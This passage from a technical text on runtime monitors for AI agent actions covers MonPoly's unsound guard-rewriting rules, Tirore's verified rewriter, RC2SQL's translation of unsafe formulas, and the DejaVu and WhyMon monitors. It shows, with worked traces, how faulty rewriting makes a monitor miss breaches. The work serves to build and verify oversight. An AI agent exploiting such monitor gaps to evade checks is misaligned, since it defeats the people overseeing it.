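This rewriting is correct only because the interval excludes 0. With SINCE[0,60], a mention at the present time point would satisfy the original formula for every value of s, while the rewritten formula would require an open event. Müller states such rules for "strict" versions of the temporal operators, which exclude the present. VeriMon's language has no strict operators, so Tirore requires the interval to exclude 0. This requirement is slightly stronger than necessary because different time points can have the same time-stamp.

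### Eight unsound equivalences

Tirore set out to prove Müller's equivalences in Isabelle and to build a verified rewriter from them. Eight of the equivalences were false, and MonPoly's rewriter used some of these directly. All eight copied a guard into the left side of a temporal operator but gave it the wrong lower time limit.

Tirore's counterexample for SINCE uses the formula

S(y) AND ((NOT P(y) AND Q(x)) SINCE[10,12] R(x, y)).

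To apply the formula to agents, let R(x, y) now mean "request x names address y", Q(x) "request x is open", P(y) "y has approval" and S(y) "the agent sends to y". The formula then matches a send to an address if a request named that address 10 to 12 seconds ago and, at every time point since then, the request has been open and the address has lacked approval.

On the left of SINCE, nothing restricts y, so the rewriter pushes S(y) there. Müller's rule produces

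S(y) AND ((EVENTUALLY[10,12] S(y) AND Q(x) AND NOT P(y)) SINCE[10,12] R(x, y)).

The trace has four time points, and the only candidate values are x = 1 and y = 2:

| Time point | Time-stamp | Events | NOT P(2) AND Q(1) | EVENTUALLY[10,12] S(2) | EVENTUALLY[0,12] S(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | R(1,2) | false | true | true |
| 1 | 8 | Q(1) | true | false | true |
| 2 | 10 | S(2), Q(1) | true | false | true |
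| 3 | 20 | none | false | false | false |

The original formula is true at time point 2. S(2) occurs there, R(1,2) occurred 10 seconds earlier, and the left side holds at time points 1 and 2, as SINCE requires. In the rewritten formula, EVENTUALLY[10,12] S(2) must also hold at time points 1 and 2. The interval covers time-stamps 18 to 20 from time point 1, and 20 to 22 from time point 2. Both intervals contain only time point 3, where nothing happens, so the rewritten formula is false and the monitor misses the breach.

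The interval [10,12] applies to the distance between the send and the request. The left side of SINCE has to hold at the time points after the request, which are closer to the send, here 2 and 0 seconds away. Their distance from the send can fall below the lower limit but never exceeds the upper one, so the correct interval for the guard is [0,12]. The last column shows that the guard then holds at both time points. Tirore proved the corrected rules for all intervals. The correction keeps the upper limit, and the monitor would reject the new EVENTUALLY without it.

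The faulty rule adds a requirement to the left side of SINCE, so it can only remove answers from this part of the formula. If this part describes the breach, the monitor misses breaches. If it describes an exception and is under a NOT, the monitor raises false alarms.

Another of the eight rules takes the guard from the right side of SINCE instead, with ONCE in place of EVENTUALLY. In the corrected version, the left side of the example becomes ONCE[0,12] R(x, y) AND Q(x) AND NOT P(y). This guard restricts both variables and refers only to the past, so the monitor doesn't have to wait. With the lower limit of 10, the guard would not hold at time point 1, because the request is only 8 seconds old.

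### What the proof covers, and what MonPoly runs

Tirore's rewriter comes with a proof that its output has the same answer as its input. The rewriter calls itself repeatedly on parts of the formula, and its rules keep adding copies of guards, so it is not obvious that it stops. Tirore proves that it does by showing that each call receives a smaller formula than the one before. For instance, `A AND B` and `A AND C` are each smaller than `A AND (B OR C)`, although together they are larger. If no rule applies, the rewriter may swap the two sides of a formula and try again, but only once.

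A further proof shows that rewriting leaves the set of free variables unchanged. Sums and counts need this because equivalent formulas can have different free variables. Tirore did not prove that the output is monitorable or that the rewriter succeeds for any particular class of formulas. The rules for pushing negations inwards also remained unverified.

VeriMon's correctness proof starts from the formula that reaches the monitoring algorithm. When Tirore wrote, VeriMon ran inside MonPoly and depended on MonPoly's unverified rewriter, so a correct monitor could be checking the wrong formula. While verifying their own translation of database queries in Isabelle, Raszyk and colleagues found an oversight in the algorithm they had published, although later steps of their program had compensated for it.

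It is unclear whether MonPoly's developers have corrected the rules, or when. The newest download on SourceForge (2020) is version 1.1.10, dated 25 November 2020, and its README doesn't list changes. Development has moved to Bitbucket. In their 2023 retrospective, Basin and colleagues report fixing various errors in MonPoly's code over the years, but they don't mention these rules. They describe the rewriting procedure as "simple but incomplete".

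Users can check their own build with the option -check, which prints the analyzed formula. Any guard that MonPoly has added on the left of a SINCE or UNTIL should have the lower limit 0. Users can also run the original formula on Tirore's trace. If MonPoly accepts the formula but doesn't report x = 1 and y = 2 at time point 2, the rewriting is faulty.

The option -no_rw turns off the rewriter, so the monitor analyzes the formula exactly as it appears in the formula file. The developer then has to write the violation form without abbreviations and add every guard by hand. This is more work, but it suits rules where a missed breach would be serious. The developer can still use the rewriter to produce a first draft and then correct the draft's time limits.

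### How copying enlarges a formula

Distributing a guard over an OR with two sides produces two copies of the guard. A rule with several such conditions can grow much faster. Take

R AND (A1 OR B1) AND (A2 OR B2) AND ... AND (Ak OR Bk),

where R restricts all the variables. If a rewriter distributes everything to the left of each OR over that OR, it doubles the number of alternatives k times. Ten conditions then produce 1,024 alternatives, each with its own copy of R. Copying only R into each OR gives

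((R AND A1) OR (R AND B1)) AND ... AND ((R AND Ak) OR (R AND Bk)),

which has just 20 copies for ten conditions.

Tirore keeps formulas small in a similar way. When a guard has two parts joined by AND, the rewriter tries to push one part and then, if the condition fails, the other, but never both together. But some formulas need the whole guard. In flagged(x) AND x = y, neither part restricts y by itself, so pushing only one does not help a target that lacks a guard for y.

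In their retrospective, Basin and colleagues discuss a short formula that simple copying cannot repair:

p(x) AND (q(x, y) SINCE r(y))

Let p(x) mean "the agent uses tool x", q(x, y) mean "tool x is enabled for user y" and r(y) mean "user y logs in". When y logs in, the SINCE part is true for every value of x. Only p(x) can restrict x there, but p(x) is outside the SINCE part, and moving it inside would require an EVENTUALLY without an upper limit.

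A tool called MFOTL2RANF, based on work by Martin Raszyk, translates such formulas automatically into relational algebra normal form, extended to temporal operators. For this formula it distinguishes three cases:

- An event q(x, y) occurred at or before the login.
- The first such event came after the login.
- No such event occurred, and p(x) has to supply the value of x.

The rewritten formula has three alternatives joined by OR, which together contain five SINCE-related conditions on q(x, y) and r(y). It also has an extra variable that indicates infinite answers.

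A shorter form is possible if we ask only whether the login happens now or earlier:

(p(x) AND r(y)) OR (p(x) AND (q(x, y) SINCE (q(x, y) AND PREV r(y))))

The first side covers the case where y logs in now. The second covers an earlier login, where the tool must have been enabled at the next time point and at every one since. Both sides have the free variables x and y, every part has a finite table, and no part refers to the future.

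In 2023, Basin and colleagues were still adding the automatic translation to their monitors and did not know whether it could be extended to inequalities, sums and rules that refer to themselves. Huerta y Munive argues for changing the monitor instead, as in the larger fragment that includes "historically", because a separate translation step would arguably be less efficient. This argument is based on the design of the two approaches, and the paper gives no measurements to support it.

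### A report that some manager must approve

Rewriting can only help if the formula has a suitable guard somewhere. The tool description's rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days shows what happens otherwise. If the developer leaves m free, the violation form is

publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m, r).

The guard publish(r) restricts r, but nothing restricts m, so the set of breaches is infinite. No equivalent formula can have a finite table, so a rewriter can't make the formula monitorable without changing its answer.

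With FORALL m in front of the rule, the violation form becomes

EXISTS m. (publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m, r)).

Now only r is free, so the complete answer is finite. But before the monitor can remove the column for m, it has to compute the part in parentheses, which is the same infinite set of pairs as before. No matter where the rewriter pushes publish(r), it doesn't restrict m.

In the form that Basin and colleagues write by hand,

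publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m, r),

the event approve(m, r) restricts m directly under its quantifier, so every part has a finite table.

To compare the three formulas, suppose that the agent publishes "plan" on day 0 and "budget" on day 1, that Ann approves "plan" on day 3, and that nobody approves "budget":

| Treatment of m in the violation form | Answer for day 0 | Answer for day 1 |
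|---|---|---|
| m is free | "plan" with everyone except Ann | "budget" with everyone |
| EXISTS m before the NOT | "plan" | "budget" |
| EXISTS m after the NOT | none | "budget" |

Only the last row matches the intended rule. Moving EXISTS after the NOT changes the answer for "plan", because "somebody did not approve" becomes "nobody approved". An automatic rewriter must not make this change, because it cannot determine which meaning the developer intended.

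If the rule really did require every manager's approval, the developer would need an event that lists the managers. Suppose that the recorder writes manager(m) for each of them into every time point. The violation form is then

publish(r) AND EXISTS m. (manager(m) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m, r)).

A monitor still rejects this version, because the table for manager(m) has no column for r. This time the push condition is met, since r is free but unrestricted inside the quantifier and publish(r) restricts it. Copying the guard gives

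publish(r) AND EXISTS m. (publish(r) AND manager(m) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m, r)),

which is monitorable. The developer can also drop the quantifier and the second publish(r) to learn which managers failed to approve each report. The answer is finite either way, because m now ranges over recorded managers.

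## Formulas whose answer is finite on some data and infinite on other data

A formula can fail the safe-range test and still have a finite answer on nearly every log. Take a company that splits a confidential record into a batch of files so that no single person holds all of it. The agent may share individual files, but nobody may end up with the whole batch. The violation form describes the people with whom every file in the batch was shared:

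FORALL f. (batch(f) IMPLIES shared(a, f))

Here batch(f) means that f is in the current batch, and shared(a, f) means that the agent has shared f with a, now or earlier. So far, Ann has received "plan" and "key", Bob has received "plan", and Carl has received "memo", which is unrelated to the record.

If the batch consists of "plan" and "key", the answer is Ann. If it contains only "plan", the answer is Ann and Bob. If the batch is empty, nobody can lack a file from it, so every string satisfies the formula. MonPoly and VeriMon reject the formula because of this one case, even if the batch is never empty in a particular log.

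### Relative safety

A formula is relatively safe on given data if its answer on those data is finite. The definition assumes an infinite domain, because over a finite domain every answer is finite.

Domain independence concerns a formula on all possible data, and relative safety concerns it on one set of data. The batch formula is domain dependent, but it is relatively safe whenever the batch contains a file. A domain-independent formula is relatively safe on all data. The converse fails, since Nutt's query for the persons who love everyone is relatively safe on all data but domain dependent.

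Although no program can decide domain independence for every formula, a program can decide relative safety once the data are fixed. One method, from Ailamazyan and colleagues, adds a few fresh values to the active domain. The answer is infinite exactly when it contains a fresh value, as happens with an empty batch.

Database theorists studied this task as "capturability". As Raszyk and colleagues recount, Michael Kifer (1988) called a class of queries capturable if an algorithm can list the complete answer to any query in the class on any data. This excludes the batch formula, since no algorithm can finish listing every string. Arnon Avron and Yoram Hirshfeld (1991) objected that Kifer's definition admits only domain-independent queries. They required only that the algorithm determine whether the answer is finite and, if so, list it. The method with fresh values achieves this for all formulas,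 but its tables are too large to be practical. Raszyk and colleagues achieve it for infinite domains with ordinary table operations.

Their main example is a larger version of the batch formula. It returns the suspicious brands together with the users who made them suspicious by giving all their products the same score:

brand(b) AND EXISTS s. FORALL p. (product(b, p) IMPLIES review(p, u, s))

Here a brand corresponds to the batch, its products to the files, and the reviewers to the people. The query looks for users who gave all of a brand's products the same score. The answer is finite if every brand has a product, but if some brand has none, every string counts as such a user and the answer is infinite. Since the query is domain dependent, Raszyk and colleagues translate it into two formulas.

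### One formula for the verdict and one for the answer

The translation accepts any formula without temporal operators and produces two safe-range formulas. The first, called the verdict formula here, has no free variables and is true exactly if the original answer is infinite. If it is false, the second formula has the same answer as the original. For the batch formula, the translation runs as follows:

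1. Replace FORALL, which gives NOT EXISTS f. (batch(f) AND NOT shared(a, f)). The event batch(f) restricts f, but nothing restricts a.
2. Choose a guard for a. The only event that contains a is shared(a, f), so the guard is EXISTS f. shared(a, f), "the agent has shared something with a".
3. For the values that the guard covers, conjoin the guard to the formula. The candidates are now Ann, Bob and Carl.
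4. For all other values, shared(a, f) is false whatever f is, so replace it with FALSE. This leaves NOT EXISTS f. batch(f), or "the batch is empty".

The variable a has disappeared in step 4. The uncovered values therefore either all satisfy the formula or all fail it, and there are infinitely many of them. So the verdict formula is

NOT EXISTS f. batch(f),

and the answer formula is

(EXISTS f. shared(a, f)) AND NOT EXISTS f. (batch(f) AND NOT shared(a, f)).

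| Files in the batch | Verdict formula | Result of the answer formula | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan, key | false | ann | ann |
| plan | false | ann, bob | ann, bob |
| none | true | ann, bob, carl | every string |

In the last row, the answer formula still returns three names, so a program has to evaluate the verdict formula first. When the verdict is "infinite", the answer formula's result need not include the part of the answer that is in the log. For NOT mentioned(a), the translation gives TRUE as the verdict formula and FALSE as the answer formula, so the answer formula returns nothing even if the log contains addresses that the user never mentioned.

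If a formula has more than one unrestricted variable, the program treats them one after the other. For mentioned(a) OR approved(b), the verdict formula comes out as

(EXISTS a. mentioned(a)) OR (EXISTS b. approved(b)).

This formula is relatively safe only on data without mentions or approvals, where its answer is empty, so unlike the batch formula it is never useful.

Sometimes a variable depends on another variable instead of an event. The formula approved(b) AND (a = b OR outage()) pairs each approved address b with itself and, during an outage, with every other address. No event contains a, so a has no guard. The program adds a case in which a equals b and substitutes b for a, which leaves approved(b) AND a = b. In the remaining case, a = b is false, and the verdict formula becomes outage() AND EXISTS b. approved(b).

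Richard Hull and Jianwen Su used the same three cases in 1994, but with the whole active domain as the guard. Van Gelder and Topor used smaller guards, but their translation covered only evaluable formulas. Raszyk and colleagues combine Hull and Su's three cases with Van Gelder and Topor's smaller guards.

Quantified variables get the same treatment before the free ones. In the query for brands and users, the score s has the guard EXISTS p. review(p, u, s), "user u gave the score s to something". An uncovered score satisfies the rest of the formula only if the brand has no products. An infinite domain always contains an uncovered score, so the program can drop the quantifier in this case without any loss. After it has also split the cases for u, the verdict formula for the whole query is

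EXISTS b. (brand(b) AND NOT EXISTS p. product(b, p)),

or "some brand has no products".

Dropping the quantifier is wrong for variables with finitely many values. The formula EXISTS v. NOT seen(v) becomes TRUE, which is correct if v ranges over strings. If v can only be on or off, the original formula is false once both values have occurred, but its translation is still true. A developer should list the possible values of such a variable as data.

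### How the choice of guards affects the cost

The guard EXISTS p. review(p, u, s) restricts the user u and the score s together. Van Gelder and Topor's translation restricts them separately, by "u reviewed something" and "someone gave the score s", and may then have to combine every such user with every such score.

Raszyk and colleagues construct a dataset where this matters. There are n brands with one product each, and each of m users has reviewed every product. Each user gives every product the same score, and no two users give the same score. The data contain only m distinct user-score pairs, but the separate guards allow m² pairs. Combining these with the products produces a table of n·m² rows. The new translation takes time proportional to n + m + n·m, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a thousand brands and a thousand users, this is about a million steps instead of a billion.

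For every fixed formula over an infinite domain, the general theorem bounds the evaluation time by a sum of products of guard-table sizes. The gain over the older translation depends on the data. On a five-star scale, for example, combining all users with all scores gives at most five times as many user-score pairs as the reviews contain.

Even with good guards, evaluating the batch formula directly requires a table that pairs every recipient with every batch file, from which the program removes the pairs in "shared". With 10,000 recipients and 1,000 files, the table has ten million rows. Raszyk and colleagues avoid this table by counting, generalizing an optimization by Claußen and colleagues (1997). The program counts how many of the batch's files each person has received. If the batch contains two files, and Ann has received both but Bob only one, then only Ann has the whole batch.

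### What Isabelle has checked

*Making Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries Safe-Range* contains the machine-checked proof that both output formulas are safe-range, that the verdict formula is true exactly when the original answer is infinite, and that the answer formula is correct otherwise. The proof also covers an executable version of the translation, which Raszyk and Traytel describe as a first step towards a verified tool.

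The proof does not cover the bound on evaluation time. RC2SQL, the tool that Raszyk and colleagues tested, is a separate program of about 1,000 lines written in OCaml. It turns the two safe-range formulas into relational algebra normal form, optimizes them and produces two SQL queries. The proof would not rule out an error in these later steps or in the database system that runs the queries.

*Practical Relational Calculus Query Evaluation* (Raszyk, Basin and colleagues, 2022), which presented the conference version of the translation, contained the oversight that the Isabelle work exposed. Its algorithm mishandled formulas with several equalities. For example, it built B(x) AND (x = y AND y = z) instead of the safe-range formula (B(x) AND x = y) AND y = z. The subformula x = y AND y = z does not restrict any variable to finitely many values by itself, so the result was not safe-range, although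 the theorem claimed it was. The corrected algorithm adds the equalities one at a time, in a suitable order.

### Tests on generated and real data

Random data make poor tests for such formulas. Hardly anyone in a random batch receives every file, so most answers are empty and a slow method can look fast. Raszyk and colleagues therefore wrote Data Golf, which generates test data for a given formula. It starts with n rows that the answer must contain and n that it must not. Then it fills the event tables so that every part of the formula is true of at least n rows and false of at least n others.

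They generated ten random formulas with 14 parts each. All ten were evaluable, so that Van Gelder and Topor's translation could take part, but none was safe-range. No implementation of the older translation was available, so Raszyk and colleagues built one by modifying their own program. The other competitors were DDD, LDD and a variant of MonPoly, which represent infinite relations by compressed graphs called binary decision diagrams. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds on a laptop processor. These are the times in seconds, with PostgreSQL as the database system for both translations:

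| Method | n = 500 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RC2SQL | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 2.2 |
| Van Gelder and Topor | 0.2 to 15.6 | 1.0 to 3.0 on six formulas, over 300 on four |
| DDD | 1.2 to 17.9, with one crash | over 300 on all |
| LDD | 9.0 to 206.0 | over 300 on all |
| MonPoly variant | 10.2 to 103.3 | over 300 on all |

At n = 120,000, RC2SQL took between 2.8 and 14.1 seconds. The method with fresh values exceeded the limit in every experiment, including the smallest.

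Another experiment used five formulas that are not evaluable and have much the same shape as the batch formula. Each ran once on data with an infinite answer and once on data with a finite one, with n = 4,000. RC2SQL took about half a second on each infinite case and at most 1.5 seconds on the finite ones. DDD took 68.6 seconds on the finite case that took RC2SQL 1.5 seconds. The finite cases are the fairer comparison because, in the infinite cases, RC2SQL reports only that the answer is infinite, while the other tools compute a representation of the whole infinite set.

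The real data came from Amazon reviews in two categories: gift cards, with 147,194 reviews of 1,548 products, and musical instruments, with 1,512,530 reviews of 120,400 products. Besides the two queries about suspicious brands, there was a harder one, in which a user must have reviewed each product of the brand with the same score or with the same text. The times are again in seconds:

| Query | Category | RC2SQL | Van Gelder and Topor | DDD |
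|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brands | gift cards | 1.6 | 1.9 | 61.3 |
| Brands | instruments | 8.4 | 10.0 | over 300 |
| Brands and users | gift cards | 2.5 | not applicable | 61.0 |
| Brands and users | instruments | 11.9 | not applicable | over 300 |
| Same score or same text | gift cards | 4.9 | over 300 | 126.7 |
| Same score or same text | instruments | 51.3 | over 300 | over 300 |

LDD and the MonPoly variant exceeded the limit on all six. For the plain brands query, the two translations were almost equally fast, partly because counting made up for the older translation's larger guards. Counting also helped RC2SQL on the query for brands and users, which took 2.5 seconds on the gift cards with counting and 131.8 seconds without it. On the ten random formulas, counting brought RC2SQL no clear benefit.

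These results are good evidence that the translation is fast on stored data. They are weaker evidence of how often real data produce an infinite answer, because Raszyk and colleagues included only brands with at least three products, which guaranteed a verdict of "finite" on the Amazon data. None of the experiments used a trace, in which the tables change from one time point to the next.

### Formulas with temporal operators

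If the recorder writes batch(f) to the trace only when the user adds a file, the batch is empty at nearly every other time point, and the answer there is infinite. To avoid this, the recorder can repeat the current batch at each time point, or the author can write ONCE batch(f) if files never leave the batch.

A monitor can apply the translation directly as long as the infinite answers arise outside the temporal operators. ONCE shared(a, f), for example, is just another finite table by the time the monitor needs it. An infinite answer inside an operator is harder to handle. Take

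ONCE FORALL f. (batch(f) IMPLIES shared(a, f)),

The formula "at some time, a had every file in the batch" has an infinite answer from the first time point with an empty batch onward. If the formula also contains the guard send(a) outside ONCE, the complete answer is finite again. The monitor therefore has to record that every value satisfied the part inside ONCE, and cannot stop with the verdict "infinite".

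Martin Raszyk's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *Efficient, Expressive, and Verified Temporal Query Evaluation* (2022), covers temporal formulas. In the same year, Huerta y Munive wrote that the temporal extension of the translation still had to be verified and integrated into VeriMon+. In 2023, Basin and colleagues described the integration into their monitors as work in progress.

### A verdict that arrives during the run

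With this translation, a monitor could accept every formula, including those with mistakes. Whoever wrote the whole-batch rule might then learn of the empty batch only when the monitor reports "infinite" mid-run, perhaps months after writing the rule. A safe-range test would have rejected the formula before the first run.

The late verdict is also hard to act on because it doesn't identify a person, and RC2SQL cannot determine whether Bob belongs to an infinite answer. A monitor that treats "infinite" as a breach will stop the agent for no reason when a batch is empty, but one that ignores the verdict may miss a real breach under some other formula.

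But the translation needs no data, so the author can read the verdict formula before the agent starts. For the batch rule, it is "the batch is empty", which identifies the forgotten case more precisely than MonPoly's message about a part under NOT. The author can then add the condition that a has received at least one file from the batch:

(EXISTS f. (batch(f) AND shared(a, f))) AND FORALL f. (batch(f) IMPLIES shared(a, f))

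This formula is safe-range. It gives the same answer as before when the batch contains a file, and no answer when the batch is empty.

Reading the verdict formula works less well for complicated rules. The formula can be long, and RC2SQL does little to simplify it. It can also describe a situation that never occurs. For example, the contradictory formula about an address that is both flagged and not flagged has the verdict formula EXISTS b. (flagged(b) AND NOT flagged(b)). A person sees at once that this is never true, but no program can recognize all such cases. If the verdict formula is FALSE, as it is for every evaluable formula, the rule's answer is finite on all data.

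The objection therefore matters most in live monitoring, where the rule's author should remove the infinite case before deployment. Most rules about an agent's actions already avoid it, because an event such as send(a) restricts the address. A late verdict does little harm to an investigator searching a finished log. If "who received every file in the batch?" returns "infinite", the investigator can add a condition and run the query again.

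## Monitors that store infinite sets

A monitor can store the answer to NOT ONCE mentioned(a) as a description instead of a list. If the user has mentioned only Ann, the description "every string except ann" covers the whole infinite set and takes almost no memory. Monitors that store such descriptions can accept formulas that MonPoly and VeriMon reject.

### Why unseen values are interchangeable

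The descriptions stay short because a formula that uses only events and equality treats all unrecorded values alike. If carl and dora occur neither in the log nor in the formula, swapping them throughout the domain leaves every event unchanged. Every equality also keeps its truth value, because a swap never makes two different values equal. Quantifiers still range over the same domain, and temporal operators don't affect the argument if the swap is the same at every time point. A formula with one free variable is therefore true of carl exactly if it is true of dora. A monitor needs to distinguish only the values in the active domain and can treat all other values as one group.

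With several variables, a single representative for the rest may not be enough. Take the statement that the user has left at least two addresses unmentioned:

EXISTS a, b. (NOT a = b AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(b))

This formula is always true over the set of all strings. But if one fresh value stands for all unmentioned addresses, a and b must both take that value, and the formula is false. Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, give an example with free variables, x = y IMPLIES p(x, y). If p holds of no unrecorded value, the formula is true of the pair (carl, dora) and false of (carl, carl).

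Ailamazyan and colleagues proved that finitely many fresh values are always enough, but only for formulas without temporal operators. Lima and colleagues think the result could conceivably extend to MFOTL with equality, but they leave the question open. If a formula never compares two variables, one fresh value is enough.

The argument fails for comparisons other than equality. Suppose 100 is the only number in the log, and the formula n < m takes m from the log. Neither 50 nor 500 is recorded, but only 50 satisfies the formula. Keeping one representative below 100 and one above doesn't fix this because, as Basin and colleagues note in their 2008 paper, order alone can define "y is the next whole number after x" as x < y AND NOT EXISTS z. (x < z AND z < y). By repeating this condition, a formula can single out 101, 102 or any other particular number. Tests on strings cause the same problem,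 since "a ends in @example.com" can distinguish between two addresses, neither of which is in the log.

Three existing designs store infinite sets. All of them allow NOT and FORALL anywhere in a formula, but they differ in other ways:

| | Automata version of MonPoly | DejaVu | WhyMon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past operators | yes | yes | yes |
| Future operators | with an upper time limit | no | with an upper time limit |
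| Time intervals on operators | yes | no | yes |
| Comparison a = b | yes | yes | no |
| Comparison a < b | yes | no | no |
| Free variables | yes | no | yes |
| Result at each time point | an automaton for all satisfying valuations | true or false | a proof for each part of the domain |

### Relations stored as automata

One version of the 2008 algorithm represents each table by a finite automaton. An automaton reads a string one character at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. If the user has mentioned only "ann", five states are enough for ONCE mentioned(a): the start, one state each for having read "a", "an" and "ann", and a dead end for all other strings. The automaton accepts a string only if it ends in the state for "ann".

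To negate the formula, the monitor swaps the automaton's accepting and rejecting states. The automaton still has five states, but it now accepts every string except "ann", including the string of forty commas.

For P AND Q, the monitor runs two automata side by side and accepts if both do. A table with two columns becomes an automaton that reads two strings in parallel, with a filler symbol after the end of the shorter one. EXISTS removes one of these strings from the input. The automaton may then have several possible next states for the same input, and the standard fix can increase the number of states exponentially.

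Time can be encoded in the same way. For SINCE, the age of each row is another track, and an automaton can check that an age has grown by the elapsed time. The rule about copying each input to the output within five time units shows how even a harmless formula can produce infinite sets. EVENTUALLY P is short for TRUE UNTIL P, and the monitor stores the stretches of upcoming time points over which TRUE holds. At time point 0 in the example of Basin and colleagues, the stored relation combines every natural number with each of ten such stretches. Its automaton is simple because it accepts any number.

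Events may also be infinite, provided an automaton can describe them. If the user writes "you can email anyone at example.com", a recorder could turn this into a mentioned relation that contains every address with that ending, and the running rule would work unchanged. With finite tables, the developer would have to add a separate event for permitted mail domains and a string test.

The main descriptions of this version and of ordinary MonPoly give no running times that compare the two directly. The 2008 paper presents no implementation, and in their 2017 tool description Basin and colleagues call the overhead of automata "significant" without giving a figure. Memory use is harder to predict than with finite tables, which are proven to stay polynomial in the number of recorded values. In 2008 it was open whether anything similar holds for automata. The 2023 retrospective by Basin and colleagues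 still lists the design, under the name MonPoly-Reg, as an online monitor for MFOTL without the syntactic restrictions of the table-based tools.

### DejaVu

*First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, presents a monitor called DejaVu, which numbers each value when it first occurs. DejaVu then stores sets of these numbers and works with them instead of the strings. With three bits per variable, the first address gets the code 000, the second 001, and so on.

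DejaVu stores each set of codes as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits. A BDD contains identical parts only once and leaves out questions whose answer makes no difference. The BDD for the set {000} checks whether each bit is 0 and ends in "yes" only if all three are. Negation swaps "yes" and "no" at the end.

This is how the sets develop on the three-event trace if the user mentions Bob afterwards:

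| Latest event | Codes in use | ONCE mentioned(a) | NOT ONCE mentioned(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentioned(ann) | ann = 000 | 000 | 001 to 111 |
| send(ann) | ann = 000 | 000 | 001 to 111 |
| send(bob) | ann = 000, bob = 001 | 000 | 001 to 111 |
| mentioned(bob) | ann = 000, bob = 001 | 000, 001 | 010 to 111 |

When Bob's address arrives with send(bob), the set for NOT ONCE mentioned(a) doesn't change. It already contained 001, which had stood for unseen strings and now stands for Bob. The set for send(a) is {001} at this time point, so DejaVu finds the breach by intersecting the two sets. After the user mentions Bob, the BDD for the last column gets smaller because the third bit no longer matters.

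The code 111 must stay reserved for values not yet seen. Suppose DejaVu assigned all eight codes and the user mentioned all eight addresses. The set for NOT ONCE mentioned(a) would be empty, and EXISTS a. NOT ONCE mentioned(a) would be false, although infinitely many addresses remain unmentioned. If codes run low, DejaVu can add a bit at the front. Codes that start with 0 keep their meaning, and all codes that start with 1 behave as 111 did before.

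Havelund and colleagues also allow the comparison a = b, which can require more than one free code. If seven addresses have codes and the user has mentioned all seven, 111 is the only code left for both a and b, so the formula about two unmentioned addresses is wrongly false. This is unlikely in practice, since 20 bits provide more than a million codes. A more serious gap is that the codes reflect the order of arrival, so they cannot be used to decide whether one amount is smaller than another.

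For each part of the formula, DejaVu keeps only the BDDs for the present and previous time points. The new set for P SINCE Q consists of the values that satisfy Q now, together with those that satisfy P now and were in the old set. This update needs no condition on the variables of P and Q. An author can enter FORALL a. (send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a)) without converting it to the violation form. However, the verdict at time point 2 is just "false", without the value that violated the rule. Here the user can see from the event that it is Bob, but with a rule that compares many past events, the user may have to search for the value.

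The operator seen(a) restricts a variable to values that have occurred so far. For example, EXISTS a. (seen(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)) is true if some address has appeared in an event but the user has never mentioned it. By including or omitting seen(a), an author specifies whether the variable ranges over only the values that have occurred or over all possible values, a distinction that is lost in evaluation over the active domain.

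Havelund and colleagues compared DejaVu with MonPoly on three rules that both tools accept. ACCESS requires a user who accesses a file to be logged in and the file to be open. FILE requires that a file was open before it is closed. FIFO requires items to leave a queue in the order in which they entered. The times are in seconds, with 20 bits per variable for DejaVu:

| Rule | Events | MonPoly | DejaVu |
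|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 11,006 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| ACCESS | 110,006 | 241.9 | 6.1 |
| ACCESS | 1,100,006 | 58,455.8 | 36.8 |
| FILE | 11,004 | 61.1 | 2.8 |
| FILE | 110,004 | 7,348.7 | 6.3 |
| FILE | 1,100,004 | unfinished after 16 hours | 30.3 |
| FIFO | 5,051 | 158.3 | 195.4 |
| FIFO | 10,101 | 1,140.0 | error |

On the longest ACCESS trace, DejaVu was nearly 1,600 times as fast as MonPoly, so storing infinite sets need not make a monitor slow. But the traces suited DejaVu's design, because each began with a long run of logins, opened files or queue entries that filled the monitor's memory before the smaller number of closing events arrived. DejaVu lost its advantage on the FIFO rule, which requires the monitor to store which items entered before which others. The error in the last row came from the BDD software, and with 40 bits DejaVu ran out of memory even on the shorter FIFO trace.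 At about 11,000 events, which is already long for an agent run, MonPoly was slightly faster on ACCESS. DejaVu has since been used as a cross-check on agent traces.

### WhyMon

WhyMon, the monitor that Lima and colleagues built, splits the domain into finitely many parts and attaches a proof to each. Take the condition send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a), with a free. At time point 2 of the three-event trace, two parts are enough:

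| Part of the domain | Verdict | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| bob | violated | send(bob) occurs at time point 2, and mentioned(bob) occurs at none of the time points 0 to 2 |
| every other string | satisfied | no send event for this string occurs at time point 2 |

For several variables, WhyMon uses a partitioned decision tree. Each level splits the values of one variable, and the proofs are at the leaves. When WhyMon combines two trees that split the same variable differently, it intersects their parts. For example, if one tree has the parts "ann" and "all but ann" and the other has "bob" and "all but bob", the combined tree has "ann", "bob" and "all but these two". WhyMon can then merge parts that have the same proof.

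The paper's main example is a stricter version of the rule about published reports. One of the author's managers must have approved each file within the seven days before its publication, and an author's managers can change over time. At the last time point, Alice, Bob and Charlie all publish file 163, and Charlie also publishes file 152. The tree splits the authors into these three people and everyone else, and then splits the files separately for each author. Its eight leaves cover all the infinitely many pairs of an author and a file. Three leaves are violations: Alice with 163, Charlie with 152, and Charlie with 163.

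The proof for Charlie and file 152 has to show that no manager approved the file in time. The only approval of file 152 was ten days old, so for every m, neither of the two time points in the last seven days contains an event approve(m, 152). This one argument replaces a separate check for each of the infinitely many values of m. Lima and colleagues justify such reuse by proving that if two valuations differ only where both have values outside the active domain, a proof that is valid for one is valid for the other. The lemma fails if a formula compares two variables, which is why WhyMon accepts x = ann but not x = y.

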